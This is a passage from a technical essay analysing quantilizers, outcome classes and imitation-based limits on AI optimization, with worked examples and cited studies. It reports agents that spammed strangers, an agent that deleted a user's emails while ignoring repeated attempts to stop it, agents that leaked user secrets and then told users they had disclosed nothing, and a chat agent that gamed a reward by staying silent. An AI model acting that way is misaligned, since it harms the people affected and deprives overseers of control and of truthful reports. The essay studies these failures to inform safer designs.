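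One of the emails went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, who was furious. Willison (2025) used the project's public logs to reconstruct how this happened in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. The model Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change, a trick familiar to programmers that reveals the author's email. It then wrote a message in the ordinary Gmail interface. The log for that morning lists emails to Anders Hejlsberg at 10:14, Python creator Guido van Rossum at 10:28, and Pike at 10:43.

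A person could easily send one email every 15 minutes, so a speed limit would have made no difference. Each message was also the kind that people send. But most people who write admiring letters to strangers get tired of it after a few and notice when nobody answers. The agents continued until recipients complained. Van Rossum replied "Stop", and the developer Dan Abramov asked the agents to confirm that they had discussed why spamming people is not kind.

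The anti-spam organisation Spamhaus defines spam as substantially similar messages sent at scale without the recipients' permission, as emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* explains. By this definition, nobody can tell whether an email is spam from that email alone. Outcome classes that describe one email at a time can't identify spam either, because they put the first email and the 500th in the same class.

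The harm in this case was modest. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, thought the emails would waste very little time, which seems right, since 300 emails at a minute each take five hours in total. But the description "sends a note of thanks" would not have limited the total to a few hundred. The organisers also had some warning. According to Willison, four of the agents had earlier sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, although they had made up most of the addresses.

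Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, had a similar failure at home after he gave the open-source personal agent OpenClaw access to his messages. Boyd told Bloomberg Law that the agent sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and also spammed random contacts (*AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages*, 2026).

Fatigue and boredom also limit how often people repeat something that isn't working. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) summarises a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. A financial firm had an agent correcting anomalies in its accounts, and a corrupted entry caused one of the agent's tools to fail. The agent kept trying to fix the entry, making over 15,000 paid requests to other software in less than an hour. Each request cost a little over $3, and the total was about $50,000.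 A human accountant might also make any one of these attempts, but if the accountant would give up after ten, at a cost of about $33, then the class "retries the failed step" has a cost ratio of 1,500.

### Side effects

Designers often describe an action by its end state, because that is what they want. Suppose they ask for an inbox with fewer than a hundred messages. A person might archive old conversations and delete newsletters, and lose one message that later turns out to matter. A program might delete everything more than a week old, including 400 messages that the owner needed. Both inboxes hold fewer than a hundred messages, so both actions are in the same class. If each lost message counts as one unit of hidden harm, L is 400.

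The people who demonstrated this task read the subject lines as they worked and would have stopped on seeing a contract, so they never had to show that they were protecting important messages. The description of the end state leaves out the method that made them careful.

Agents have done this kind of damage in practice. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes how OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment. The agent ignored a safety rule that Yue had set. A person sorting the mail by hand would have stopped when asked, but OpenClaw kept going despite Yue's repeated attempts to stop it remotely, and Yue had to intervene physically.

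The evidence is less clear in a case involving Amazon. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* summarises a Financial Times report that in December 2025 an engineer at Amazon's cloud computing service let a coding assistant called Kiro try to resolve an issue on its own. According to the newspaper, Kiro's intervention caused a 13-hour disruption to a system for exploring costs. Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role (a mistake in somebody's access permissions) and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem.

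Even if Amazon is right about the permissions, that doesn't settle how the class behaves. The cost ratio compares averages, so it depends on how often people and machines do damage when they have too much access. Engineers often hesitate before changing a live system even when nothing blocks them, but their work would be recorded only as "resolved the issue". A single disputed incident can't establish that agents hesitate less, but it does illustrate why the record needs more detail than that.

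Designers have to choose which side effects the description should record, and that choice is hard. A description that required nothing else to change would rule out almost every action, since almost every action changes something else, if only by adding a line to a log. People's own actions would fail this test, leaving the machine with hardly anything to match.

### Leaked information

An action can also do harm by leaking information to an observer, even if it leaves every file and system intact. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied this with tasks that an agent can complete correctly in several ways, only some of which reveal a secret.

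In one task, a user asks an agent to look up their role in their trade union's membership list and then register them for a community event on a different website. The event site lets people register through one of several organisations, including the union, or without one. Every option completes the registration. The user's instructions begin by telling the agent not to reveal other accounts or personal details to any website. Even so, agents that had read about the user's affiliation registered through the union in 90.3% of sessions, and the event site recorded the choice in its access log.

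The researchers built 100 tasks of this kind, covering 20 types of secret, and ran six models on them for a total of 9,760 sessions. In 7,630 of these, the agent first visited a site where it learned the secret. In the rest, it went straight to the second site, so the researchers could measure how often it chose each option without knowing the secret. They also varied which secret the agent learned and shuffled the options on the page, so that a habit of picking a particular option could not be mistaken for a leak.

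Agents that knew the secret chose the option matching it 61.1% of the time. They chose the neutral option 31.2% of the time, compared with 87.2% for agents that knew nothing. A given option was chosen in only 1.2% of sessions in which the agent held a different secret. These rates make a single click very informative. If there are four equally likely secrets, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the click matches the true one as

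0.611 / (0.611 + 3 × 0.012) ≈ 0.94.

One click therefore raises the website's confidence from 25% to about 94%.

Leakage varied widely with the type of secret. It was measured as the increase over agents without the secret, and was 73 to 96 percentage points for personal attributes, account settings and links to particular documents or assignments. It was only 3 to 14 points for the identity of a user's bank, health provider or other services, where agents frequently took a neutral option such as typing the details in by hand. Leakage averaged 71 points when the earlier task required agents to use the secret, compared with 32 when they had only come across it.

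Many agents appeared to be aware of the instruction when they broke it. In 18.1% of the sessions with a secret, the agent wrote in its notes before reaching the second site that it would not share what it had learned. It still gave the secret away in 56.7% of those sessions. In 34.5% of all leaking sessions, the agent told the user in its final message that it had disclosed nothing personal. Designers who sorted actions into classes using the agent's own report would therefore put many of the leaks under "registered the user and disclosed nothing".

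People who want to hide their union membership would probably notice the union's name on the button. But Shahriar and colleagues had no human participants, so their figures cover only the agents' side of the cost ratio. L would be about 12 if privacy-conscious users picked the revealing option 5% of the time, but about 1.2 if they picked it half the time, which would make the agents little worse than the people they replaced. The websites were also simple and artificial, and the agents kept their full history from one site to the next, which other software may not do.

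Leaks occur on real websites too. For *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) ran 180 shopping tasks on Amazon and eBay with three OpenAI models and two kinds of agent software, for 1,080 runs. The instructions mixed details the agent needed, such as a user's diabetes when buying glucose test strips, with details it did not need, such as a recent divorce. They counted a disclosure whenever another language model judged that an agent's typing, clicking or scrolling had revealed an unnecessary detail.

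Using GPT-4o with the software Browser Use, Roh and colleagues found 905 explicit disclosures through clicks and other navigation on Amazon, and 182 through typed text. A class that recorded only what the agent typed would miss five sixths of them. On eBay, the same combination produced more disclosures through text (58) than through navigation (28). In a small test with 13 invented users, the rate of disclosure rose from 58.9% to 86.0% when the agent was told to avoid using irrelevant information, perhaps because the warning drew attention to the details.

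An earlier benchmark, *AgentDAM* (2025), proposes a standard called data minimisation, under which an agent uses sensitive information only if its task requires it. It scores agents separately on finishing the task and on avoiding leaks. Classes that record only whether the agent finished would reflect the first score but not the second.

### The case for coarse classes

People use machines largely because they are fast, don't get tired, and find methods that nobody has tried. A description that recorded all four features in full would rule out most of these advantages, much as recording typing pace stopped the machine from publicising the seminar. The speed that made it possible to erase a database in nine seconds would be useful for restoring one. On this view, a machine needs coarse classes to be useful, even though they add some risk.

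AlphaStar partly supports this argument. Vinyals and colleagues report that a version trained only to imitate people ranked above 84% of human players, while the final version, which needed freedom to play differently from people to improve, ranked above 99.8%. In DeepMind's October post, the professional player Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer said the final version had the speed of the best professionals but strategies entirely its own. It reached that rank under the stricter cap on speed, and in the simplified tests a higher cap brought no improvement. So the program gained a great deal from coarse treatment of strategy, but seemingly nothing from speed beyond the cap. It still needed a fair amount of speed, since lower caps hurt it. A game in which winning is the only goal may also be a poor guide to other work.

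Preventing leaks of information may involve almost no trade-off. In AgentTell, the neutral option completes every task, so an agent barred from the revealing options could still complete them all, but the researchers designed the tasks that way. The shopping experiments are better evidence. When Roh and colleagues removed irrelevant personal details before the agent started, its success rate rose in most of the settings they tried, by up to 17.9 percentage points, and fell noticeably in only one, by 3.3 points.

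Limits on scale can prevent useful work. After the complaints, the AI Village organisers told the agents to send no unsolicited emails, and then to stop contributing to other people's code on GitHub, where some of their help might have been welcome. The agents spent much of their last day writing internal guidelines and building a form through which people could request help. Binksmith had given them email accounts to see how well they could run a shop or organise an event, both of which involve writing to people.

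How much detail to record therefore depends on the task and the feature, but designers get much better information about the benefits of a coarse class than about its harms. If dropping a feature from the description lets the machine fill more seats or close more tickets, the utility function measures the gain immediately. It doesn't measure any added annoyance, damage or loss of privacy.

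## Who chooses among actions in the same class

When a quantilizer draws the class "sends some email", the selection rule then determines how many emails to send. Random sampling ensures that the quantilizer draws a class at most 1/(qm) times as often as people act within it. Nothing limits how often the selection rule picks a particular member of the class, so it may pick the same one every time.

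Quantilizers were meant to avoid this pattern, since all the harm may lie in the favoured action. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) adds that maximizing a blend of utility and resemblance to human behaviour has the same weakness, because it also tends to settle on one action. A bonus for human-like emails might therefore change which batch the selection rule settles on, but would not restore the guarantee.

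### Three selection rules

In the seminar example, people who send any emails send 5 in 75% of cases, 50 in 22.5% and 500 in 2.5%, an average of 27.5. The rule considered earlier, which picks the highest-scoring batch, sends the maximum of 10,000, about 364 times that average.

The machine can do harm even without maximizing. Suppose it ignores the utility function and picks a batch size at random, with all sizes equally likely. It then sends about 5,000 emails on average, 182 times the human figure, and 95% of the time it sends more than anyone ever has. Nearly all the batch sizes in this class are far larger than any that people use, so a random choice does about half as much harm as a maximizing one.

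What "equally likely" means also depends on how the designers list the members of the class. If they list every possible set of recipients from an address book of 10,000 people, far more sets contain about 5,000 people than contain 5, so a random pick almost always has between 4,800 and 5,200. If they instead make a batch's probability inversely proportional to its size, so that a batch of 100 emails is a hundredth as likely as a single email, the average batch falls to about 1,020 emails.

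Under a third rule, the machine draws a human action from the class, with the same frequency as people take it, and then picks the nearest action available to it. It sends 27.5 emails on average, so L = 1. But "nearest" means nearest in number of emails, which the description "some email" leaves out. If the machine compared only the wording, one copy of a message and 10,000 copies would be equally near. The rule therefore needs a finer description than the class supplies, and designers who have that description could use it to define the classes.

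Still, picking the nearest action has an advantage over splitting the class. Suppose the machine can send emails only in multiples of 100. Splitting the class by exact number would leave the people who send 5 or 50 unmatched. The nearest-action rule sends 100 in those cases and 500 in the rest, for an average of 110. The matched share stays at 1, and L rises only to 4. But the machine no longer searches for better batches within the class, so it gains little over the people it copies.

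### Counting the selection in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a way to measure how strongly a process selects for what it prefers. If a share s of all possibilities are at least as good as the one the process reached, it has applied log₂(1/s) bits of selection. For example, reaching the best eighth takes 3 bits.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can apply at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of optimization. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves a matching result for a language model that redraws its answer until one passes a threshold. It measures the change in the model's answers by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. If a share q of the original answers passes, the divergence is exactly log(1/q).

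Picking the best of 10,000 equally weighted batches adds log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits of selection. The total is 16.6 bits, as much as a quantilizer with q = 1/100,000 could apply. Designers who chose q = 0.1 to keep the machine within ten times the human average would have allowed five times as many bits as they intended.

That total assumes that drawing the class uses all 3.3 bits, as it would if people sent email only a tenth of the time. In the seminar example, people send email 80% of the time, so drawing the class uses only 0.3 bits and the total is 13.6 bits. In both cases, at least four fifths of the selection happens inside the class.

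Far fewer bits of divergence are enough to cause most of the damage. If the machine draws ten batch sizes at random and uses the largest, it sends about 9,100 emails on average. Beirami and colleagues show that the divergence for the best of n draws is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. Earlier researchers had treated this formula as exact. For ten draws, the upper bound is about 2 bits.

A count of bits also means little without the distribution it is measured against. The rule that picks a batch at random sends 5,000 emails, yet it applies no selection relative to a distribution that weights every batch equally. Its divergence from human behaviour is infinite, because people never send most of those batches. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) argues that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem", since it determines which results count as hard to reach.

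Even with the right distribution, limiting the average number of bits is weaker than quantilizing. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a family of distances between distributions. A quantilizer corresponds to the extreme case, which limits the largest increase in any action's probability, while a limit on the KL divergence constrains only an average. With a limit of 3.3 bits, an agent could take a one-in-a-million action a fifth of the time if it otherwise behaved as people do. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could take that action at most once in 100,000 times.

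### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short output?

One criticism of quantilizers is that they amount to maximizers whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits. In a long numbered list of random draws from the base distribution, about one entry in ten belongs to the top tenth, so a maximizer that can only name an entry can do about as well as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. For a 99% chance of finding such an entry, the maximizer needs 44 to choose from, which takes about 5.5 bits instead of the 3.3 given by log₂(1/q). For smaller q, the difference stays at about two bits.

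Conversely, if the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions, a plan that takes n bits to describe has a probability of roughly 1 in 2ⁿ. A quantilizer with q close to that probability will therefore do at least as well as a maximizer limited to n bits. So if limiting an AI's output is not enough to make it safe, quantilizing seems not to be enough either.

This is roughly right about performance, but what is on the list also matters. If the entries are random motor commands for a coffee-making robot, nearly all of them make it twitch on the floor. If they are recordings of people steering the robot by joystick, who succeed half the time, then two bits are enough to choose the best of four recorded human attempts, and there is a 94% chance that at least one of the four succeeds.

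The cost bound also holds, as long as a new list is drawn each time. The maximizer can take action a only if a is among the n draws, which has probability at most n × D(a), so its expected hidden cost is at most n times the human average. The two designs could still differ internally, because a maximizer with a short output may search for ways around the limit.

This defence covers the draw of a class but not the rule for selecting an action within it. The machine uses the 13.3 bits inside "some email" to choose among batches it could send, most of which no person ever sent. Within the class, the machine is a maximizer with a short output, which only has to be long enough to specify 10,000.

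### Quantilizing over machine actions directly

Designers can bring the selection rule under the guarantee by giving up the separate draw of a class. They divide each class's human probability among its machine actions by a fixed rule, chosen in advance, and then quantilize over the machine actions themselves. If action a receives a share r(a) of its class c, the constructed distribution is

B(a) = r(a) · p(c)/m.

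The machine ranks all its actions by utility and draws from the top q of B. Taylor's theorem now holds exactly, because B covers the same actions that the machine chooses among:

Σ Q(a)κ(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ B(a)κ(a)

All selection now counts towards q, so with q = 0.1 the machine can apply at most 3.3 bits of selection, measured against B. But the sum on the right is the average hidden cost of B, a distribution that nobody has ever followed. The table compares three ways of dividing the probability in the seminar example, using the same q and the classes "some email" and "no email".

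| How "some email" is divided | Average under B | Average the machine sends | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally among batch sizes | 4,000 | 9,376 | 40,000 |
| In inverse proportion to batch size | 817 | 5,770 | 8,170 |
| As people divide it | 22 | 140 | 220 |

The theorem holds in every row. In the first row, the machine sends 426 times as many emails as people do and is still well within its limit. Under an equal division, a batch of 10,000 emails counts as no more unusual than a batch of 5.

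The limit relative to people is again L/(q·m) times the human average, but L now compares the human cost with the cost of the fixed division. Because this division doesn't depend on which action scores highest, designers can study it before any optimization, which makes L easier to investigate. With equal shares, L is 182, instead of 364 for the rule that maximizes.

### What would justify trusting the constructed distribution

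If every machine action in a class does the same hidden harm as the human actions, designers can divide the class's probability among its actions in any way. If they know how often people take each kind of action in the class, they can copy those proportions, although this again requires the finer description. If neither condition holds, they need other evidence that B is harmless.

They could let the machine draw from B at q = 1, with no selection for utility, and watch what happens. People can often recognize a harm they would not have thought to list. But 300 trials without a serious incident would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with serious harm in 1% of cases. Quantilizing at q = 0.1 could raise that to 10%. The trials would also miss harms that nobody notices, such as leaked information.

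A model trained on human behaviour is another possible source for the division, but an agent can stay close to the model while moving far from the people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple proof. Suppose people never take some action, and a model of them gives it a very small probability. The KL divergence of the people from the model is then small, and the divergence of an agent that copies the model exactly is zero. But the agent's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes takes that action.

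They also tested this with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a chat and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Its total divergence from Mixtral over a conversation could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The agents learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing too, and an empty reply earned a neutral score. With a limit of 20 nats, an agent could use much of its allowed divergence to switch to silence, and staying silent then added little more. With a limit of 10, it managed this only part of the time.

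A budget of 10 nats allows a behaviour to become about 22,000 times more likely. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the agent's behaviour probably differed more from people's than from Mixtral's. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose plain Mixtral over the 10-nat agents 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat agents 88.7%. Both budgets are comparable to the selection in the email example, which was 16.6 bits, or about 11.5 nats.

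Cohen and colleagues trace the problem to unfamiliar situations, where a careful learner cannot rule out behaviour it has no evidence about and should be especially slow to rule out simple behaviour. "Send it to the whole address book" is simpler than naming five suitable people, so a learned division may well give it some probability even if no person ever did it. More training data reduces the problem only very slowly, because new kinds of situation keep arising.

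Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a base distribution, B, that never gives an action more probability than the human distribution, D, does. If B(a) ≤ D(a) for every action, a limit on how far the agent departs from B is at least as strict as the same limit applied to D. The learner builds B by giving each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of human behaviour assigns it. The leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. The guarantee holds as long as D is among the plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to build this learner.

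Suppose the designers in the seminar example consider all three divisions in the table plausible and give each batch size the lowest share it has in any of them. Only batches of 5, 50 and 500 keep any probability, at 1 in 10,000 each, so once the machine has decided to send some email, it asks for help 99.97% of the time. If the designers can rule out the equal division, the machine acts without help about 2% of the time.

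## What fine classes rule out: machine actions with no human counterpart

A machine can be nearly useless even when its designers know exactly what people do, if it has no way of doing the same. Paul Christiano's *Against mimicry* illustrates this with a robot that needs ten seconds to stack blocks that a person stacks in three. This differs from the problem with a machine that asks for help 99.97% of the time, which is just as useless because its designers know too little about people.

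### A robot whose best imitation is failure

The person lets the pile collapse in 5% of attempts. Suppose the robot lets it collapse with probability f and stacks the blocks slowly the rest of the time. *Against mimicry* points out that for many natural measures of imitation, the best choice is f = 1.

If the robot and the person each make one attempt, the chance that they do the same thing is 0.05 × f, because a collapse is the only result they share. That chance is highest when the robot always fails (f = 1). The KL divergence of the robot from the person is infinite for any f below 1 and log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, at f = 1.

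Another measure is how hard it is to tell the robot from the person. A judge who watches one attempt and guesses who made it can be right 97.5% of the time whether the robot always fails or fails only as often as the person does, so always failing is no longer the single best choice. It becomes the single best choice again if the judge gives a probability instead and is scored on its accuracy.

A quantilizer whose classes record time also fails every time, because m is just 0.05 and only the collapse remains. With L = 1, its hidden cost is at most 20/q times the human average, or 200 times at q = 0.1.

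If the description leaves out time, the classes are "stacks the blocks" and "drops the blocks". The robot can do both, so m = 1, and at q = 0.1 it stacks the blocks every time. Suppose the only hidden cost is the time colleagues spend waiting for the table. Then L is 10/3, and the limit is about 33 times the human average. In this case the coarser classes let the robot stack the blocks and also give a tighter limit.

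The designers want slow, successful stacking, which the person never does. *Against mimicry* concludes that they should not even want a guarantee that the robot will do only what a person would do.

### Sudoku and the hidden loss of matched behaviour

Designers can calculate that m is 0.05 in the blocks example, but they may get no such warning when the base distribution comes from a learned imitator. In Taylor's Sudoku example, from *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, the AI learns a distribution over ways of filling in the grid by imitating a person. The AI can solve the puzzle only by its own method, so its imitations of the person usually fail.

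Suppose one in 10,000 of these imitations is correct. A quantilizer can make correct grids at most 1/q times as common, so it solves at most one puzzle in a thousand with q = 0.1. It needs q = 0.0001 to solve every puzzle, and its hidden cost could then be 10,000 times the imitator's average.

The learned probabilities still add up to 1, so designers see only an agent that performs badly, and the obvious remedy is to lower q. The guarantee is also now relative to a clumsy imitator instead of people.

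Taylor considers replacing the quantilizer's strict limit with a looser one from the same family of distances. The AI might then solve the puzzle, but it could fill in the grid in some ways far more often than the imitator does, so there would be little guarantee that its method was human-like.

A description that records only the finished grid avoids the difficulty, because the AI can reach the same grid by its own method. This is harmless if the AI tries every combination on its own computer. But it could also get the grid by breaking into the puzzle-setter's account and copying the answer.

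### Matching people by holding back

Whether an extra detail in the description lowers m depends on the direction in which the machine differs from people. Including pace, for example, lowers m for a machine that is slower than people, but not for a faster one that can wait. When the description included typing pace, the seminar machine lost most of its options only because it had no way to slow down. Most software could pause between messages. Sending 500 emails at one every 30 seconds would take a little over four hours, which is a real drawback but leaves m unchanged.

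The machine can also limit itself to human levels on other features where it exceeds people, for example by contacting fewer recipients than it could or ignoring files that a person in its position could not open. Designers can record such features without losing matched behaviour, and doing so lowers the cost ratio when the feature causes the harm. They still have to measure the right thing, since AlphaStar had a low average speed but acted very fast in battles.

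Holding back does not help when the machine lacks something people have. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, give several examples from robotics. A self-driving car may not recognise the hand gestures that a human driver sees at a junction, and a humanoid robot's body differs from a human body. Even two robots of the same model differ slightly because of manufacturing flaws and wear. The researchers call the resulting error misspecification, and note that neither a better algorithm nor more computing power can remove it.

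Greater skill does not guarantee the ability to imitate. Forum notes by Eli give the example of the Go master Shuusaku. It is harder to build a program that imitates his play well enough to fool a scholar than one that beats him. Similarly, people are much smarter than pocket calculators but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper.

In extreme cases, no machine action has a human counterpart. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* observes that a person who can only walk and a machine that can only crawl share no way of moving, although both can cross a room. Office work probably lies well between this extreme and a perfect match, and researchers have begun to measure how much the workflows of people and software agents overlap. People can increase the overlap by demonstrating with the machine's own tools or by choosing methods it can copy.

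### Rescale, hand over or substitute

When some human behaviour still has no machine counterpart, designers can rescale the probabilities of the remaining behaviours, hand the task to a person, or let the machine take the closest action available to it. The table shows 100 block-stacking jobs at q = 0.1, with waiting time as the only hidden cost. The limits are multiples of the human average.

| Response | Stacked by robot | Stacked by person | Collapsed | Limit |
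|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale what remains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Hand over to a person | 0 | 95 | 5 | 11 |
| Take the nearest action | 100 | 0 | 0 | 33 |

Rescaling is the easiest to run, since it needs no person and no judgement about which actions are similar. But it keeps only the human behaviour that the machine can carry out, regardless of safety or quality. Suppose a help desk solves 90% of problems by talking the caller through them and 10% by resetting the account, which wipes the caller's settings. A machine that cannot hold a conversation would reset every account, wiping settings ten times as often as the staff do. Drawing from the top q/m instead of the top q doesn't help, because resetting is the only option left.

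If the machine hands tasks over, it keeps all the human classes and draws from their top fraction q without dividing by m. When it draws a class it cannot reach, a person does the job in the usual way. The cost of the machine's own actions is then at most L/q times the human average, and the person's work adds at most the human average. The total is therefore at most (L/q + 1) times that average, however small m is. With q = 0.1 and L = 1, the limit is 11 times the average.

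Handing jobs over takes up the person's time, possibly a lot of it. If the machine can match a share m of human behaviour, the share of jobs it hands over can reach (1 − m)/q, because the classes it can't match may be the highest-scoring ones. At q = 0.1, a machine that can match 95% of human behaviour may hand over half of its jobs.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies a learner that asks the person it imitates for help when plausible models of that person disagree. In the paper's toy example, the learner assists a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, the agent answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. A client quits if the recommendations clearly fail to follow the right pattern. In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps each, the learner asked the agent for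 help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Clients make requests in three eighths of the steps, so the learner asked for help with roughly 4% of requests.

That result is encouraging when the machine only lacks knowledge of what the human would do. The travel assistant can give any answer the agent can, so once it has learned the agent's habits, it rarely needs to ask. But the stacking robot already knows that the person would stack the blocks in three seconds, so it would hand over just as many jobs after a year of learning as on its first day.

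Substituting the nearest action looks best in the table because the robot stacks all the blocks. Substitution removes m from the formula, but L must now compare each human class with the machine action that replaces it. If L was 1 for the matched classes, substitution gives a tighter limit than rescaling as long as the new L is below 1/m. For the robot, this holds as long as slow stacking is less than 20 times as harmful as fast stacking.

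Designers cannot check this condition without knowing the hidden costs, and which outcome is "nearest" depends on what they compare. Suppose the blocks collapse after two seconds in a failed attempt, and a slow success takes ten. If designers compare only times, a three-second success is closer to the collapse than to the slow success, so by that measure the robot should drop the blocks. Comparing the final position of the blocks gives the sensible answer, but it amounts to leaving time out of the classes.

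*Against mimicry* suggests that a person could score how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour, and the machine could maximize that score. This would bring human judgement into the comparison, but it would also bring back maximization, so the machine might find actions that look right to the person while doing hidden harm.

In tasks with several steps, choosing the nearest match for each step may also fail to produce a good overall result. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a robot arm that can bring a peg close to a hole but, without a sense of touch, cannot insert it as a person would. Another robot might manage the second half of a backflip but have no way to reach the halfway point. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues recommend that a learner also practise from positions that good strategies within its own abilities would reach, and argue that it has to interact with its surroundings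 to discover which of its unavoidable mistakes are serious. A quantilizer's utility function does not record some of the harm from such mistakes, so somebody would have to watch for it.

### Behaviour missing from the demonstrations

Fine classes would cause a second problem even for a machine that could do everything people do. Designers learn p(c) from a finite set of demonstrations, and the finer the classes, the more human behaviour is missing from that set. More demonstrations reduce this error, but they don't fix misspecification, because a robot that needs ten seconds to stack blocks will still need ten seconds after watching a million people do it.

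Statisticians call the probability that the next observation belongs to a class not yet seen the "missing mass". *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem to Alan Turing and Irving Good, who worked on it in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. The Good–Turing estimate is very simple:

missing mass ≈ (number of classes seen exactly once) / (number of demonstrations).

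This works because the estimate is the share of demonstrations whose class would be new to someone who had seen only the others. That is true of a demonstration if, and only if, its class occurs once in the whole set. Kalai and Vempala (2023) state in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, averaged over possible samples of N demonstrations, the estimate is never too low and is too high by at most 1/N.

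A particular sample can be further off. According to a bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the error is at most

1/N + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ)/N)

with probability at least 1 − γ. For 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, γ is 0.05 and the error is at most about 0.16.

Suppose the department records 1,000 seminars and sorts them into 10 classes, each of which occurs many times. No class occurs exactly once, so the estimate is zero. The general error bound is looser than it needs to be here, because with only 10 classes the average missing mass cannot exceed about 0.4%, whatever the probabilities of the classes.

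Now suppose the description also includes the wording, the hour and the order of recipients, and 700 classes occur exactly once. The estimate is 700/1,000, so about 70% of what people do next will fall in unrecorded classes, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 86%. A machine that may act only in recorded classes is therefore barred from most human behaviour, even if it can match every recorded class.

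The recorded classes also look more common than they are. Suppose that, of the other 300 demonstrations, 200 fall in classes that occur exactly twice. If we set aside any one of those 200, its class occurs once among the rest. So about 20% of new behaviour will fall in classes seen once, but these classes make up 70% of the record. A quantilizer that uses recorded frequencies as probabilities therefore overestimates the probability of these classes by a factor of 3.5 on average. With q = 0.1, it could take such actions 35 times as often as people do, instead of 10 times.

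More demonstrations may help only slowly. Kalai and Vempala note that in collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, the share of items that appear exactly once often stays roughly constant as the collection grows. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues say that developers of self-driving cars keep encountering new road conditions even with enormous datasets. If the description includes exact keystroke timing, the estimate stays at practically 100%.

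A related result covers tasks with many steps. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, analyse a learner that copies an expert in every situation it has seen. Its expected shortfall comes only from runs that reach a situation missing from the demonstrations. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the limit on this shortfall is proportional to

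(number of possible situations) × (number of steps)² / (number of demonstrations).

If we split every situation into ten finer ones, we therefore need ten times as many demonstrations to keep the same limit. The square appears because an early mistake can spoil all the steps that follow. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that no learner can improve on this limit by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if it questions the expert as it practises.

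A learned model can fill some of the gaps. If people have sent 48 emails and 51 emails, it can infer that they also sometimes send 50. It cannot infer arbitrary details, such as which sandwich somebody ate at which café. For such details, Kalai and Vempala prove that a language model whose probabilities match real frequencies must make things up at a rate close to the Good–Turing estimate. If 700 of 1,000 facts were seen once, their theorem implies that at least 48% of the model's statements would be false. This assumes that false possibilities vastly outnumber true ones, and that unseen possibilities are about equally likely to be true.

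If fine outcome classes differ in details like these, the same trade-off applies to a model of human actions. It can either reproduce only recorded behaviour, which gives unseen behaviour no probability, or generate new behaviour, much of which may be things nobody does. A model that predicts people well overall can therefore still be a poor base distribution under fine classes.

### When prediction leaves nothing to choose from

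If the designers solve the estimation problem completely, however, a very accurate predictor might assign probability 0.999 to a particular person sending five emails on a particular afternoon. The alternatives together have a probability of 0.001, which a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can raise to at most 0.01. It would send five emails at least 99% of the time, so it would hardly improve on imitation. To choose freely among the alternatives, it would need q = 0.001 or less, and the alternatives might then reflect the predictor's errors more than anything the person would do.

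This objection holds for a predictor that knows everything relevant, but designers can decide what to tell it. The seminar figures have a useful spread because they combine different people and occasions. Designers could ask what some member of the department would do, without saying which one. They could also vary incidental circumstances, such as the order of the options or what the person has just been reading, and combine the predictions. This makes sense if people often pass over a good plan because it did not occur to them, rather than because they considered and rejected it.

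Some circumstances affect how good an action is as well as whether people think of it. A slightly colder room might change which plan comes to mind, and it also changes whether somebody should wear a coat. In the seminar example, people might send 500 emails only when 500 people have signed up for announcements. If the predictor does not know about the sign-up list, it gives that action a probability of 2%, and the machine may choose it when nobody has signed up. If an unwanted email is ten times as annoying as a requested one, the cost ratio for that class is 10, even though the machine sends exactly as many emails as people do.

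Fine classes can restore some spread without withholding information. The predictor may be certain that the person will send five emails but unsure of the subject line, so a quantilizer could pick a subject line that fills more seats. But this again requires enough demonstrations to estimate how often people use each kind of subject line.

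## From one email to ten thousand: small differences and repeated actions

Because fine classes need so many demonstrations, designers will be tempted to use simpler ones. They might treat nearly equal numbers of emails as the same, or compare the machine with people one message at a time. Either choice can permit the machine to send 10,000 emails, though both look harmless.

### A chain of small differences

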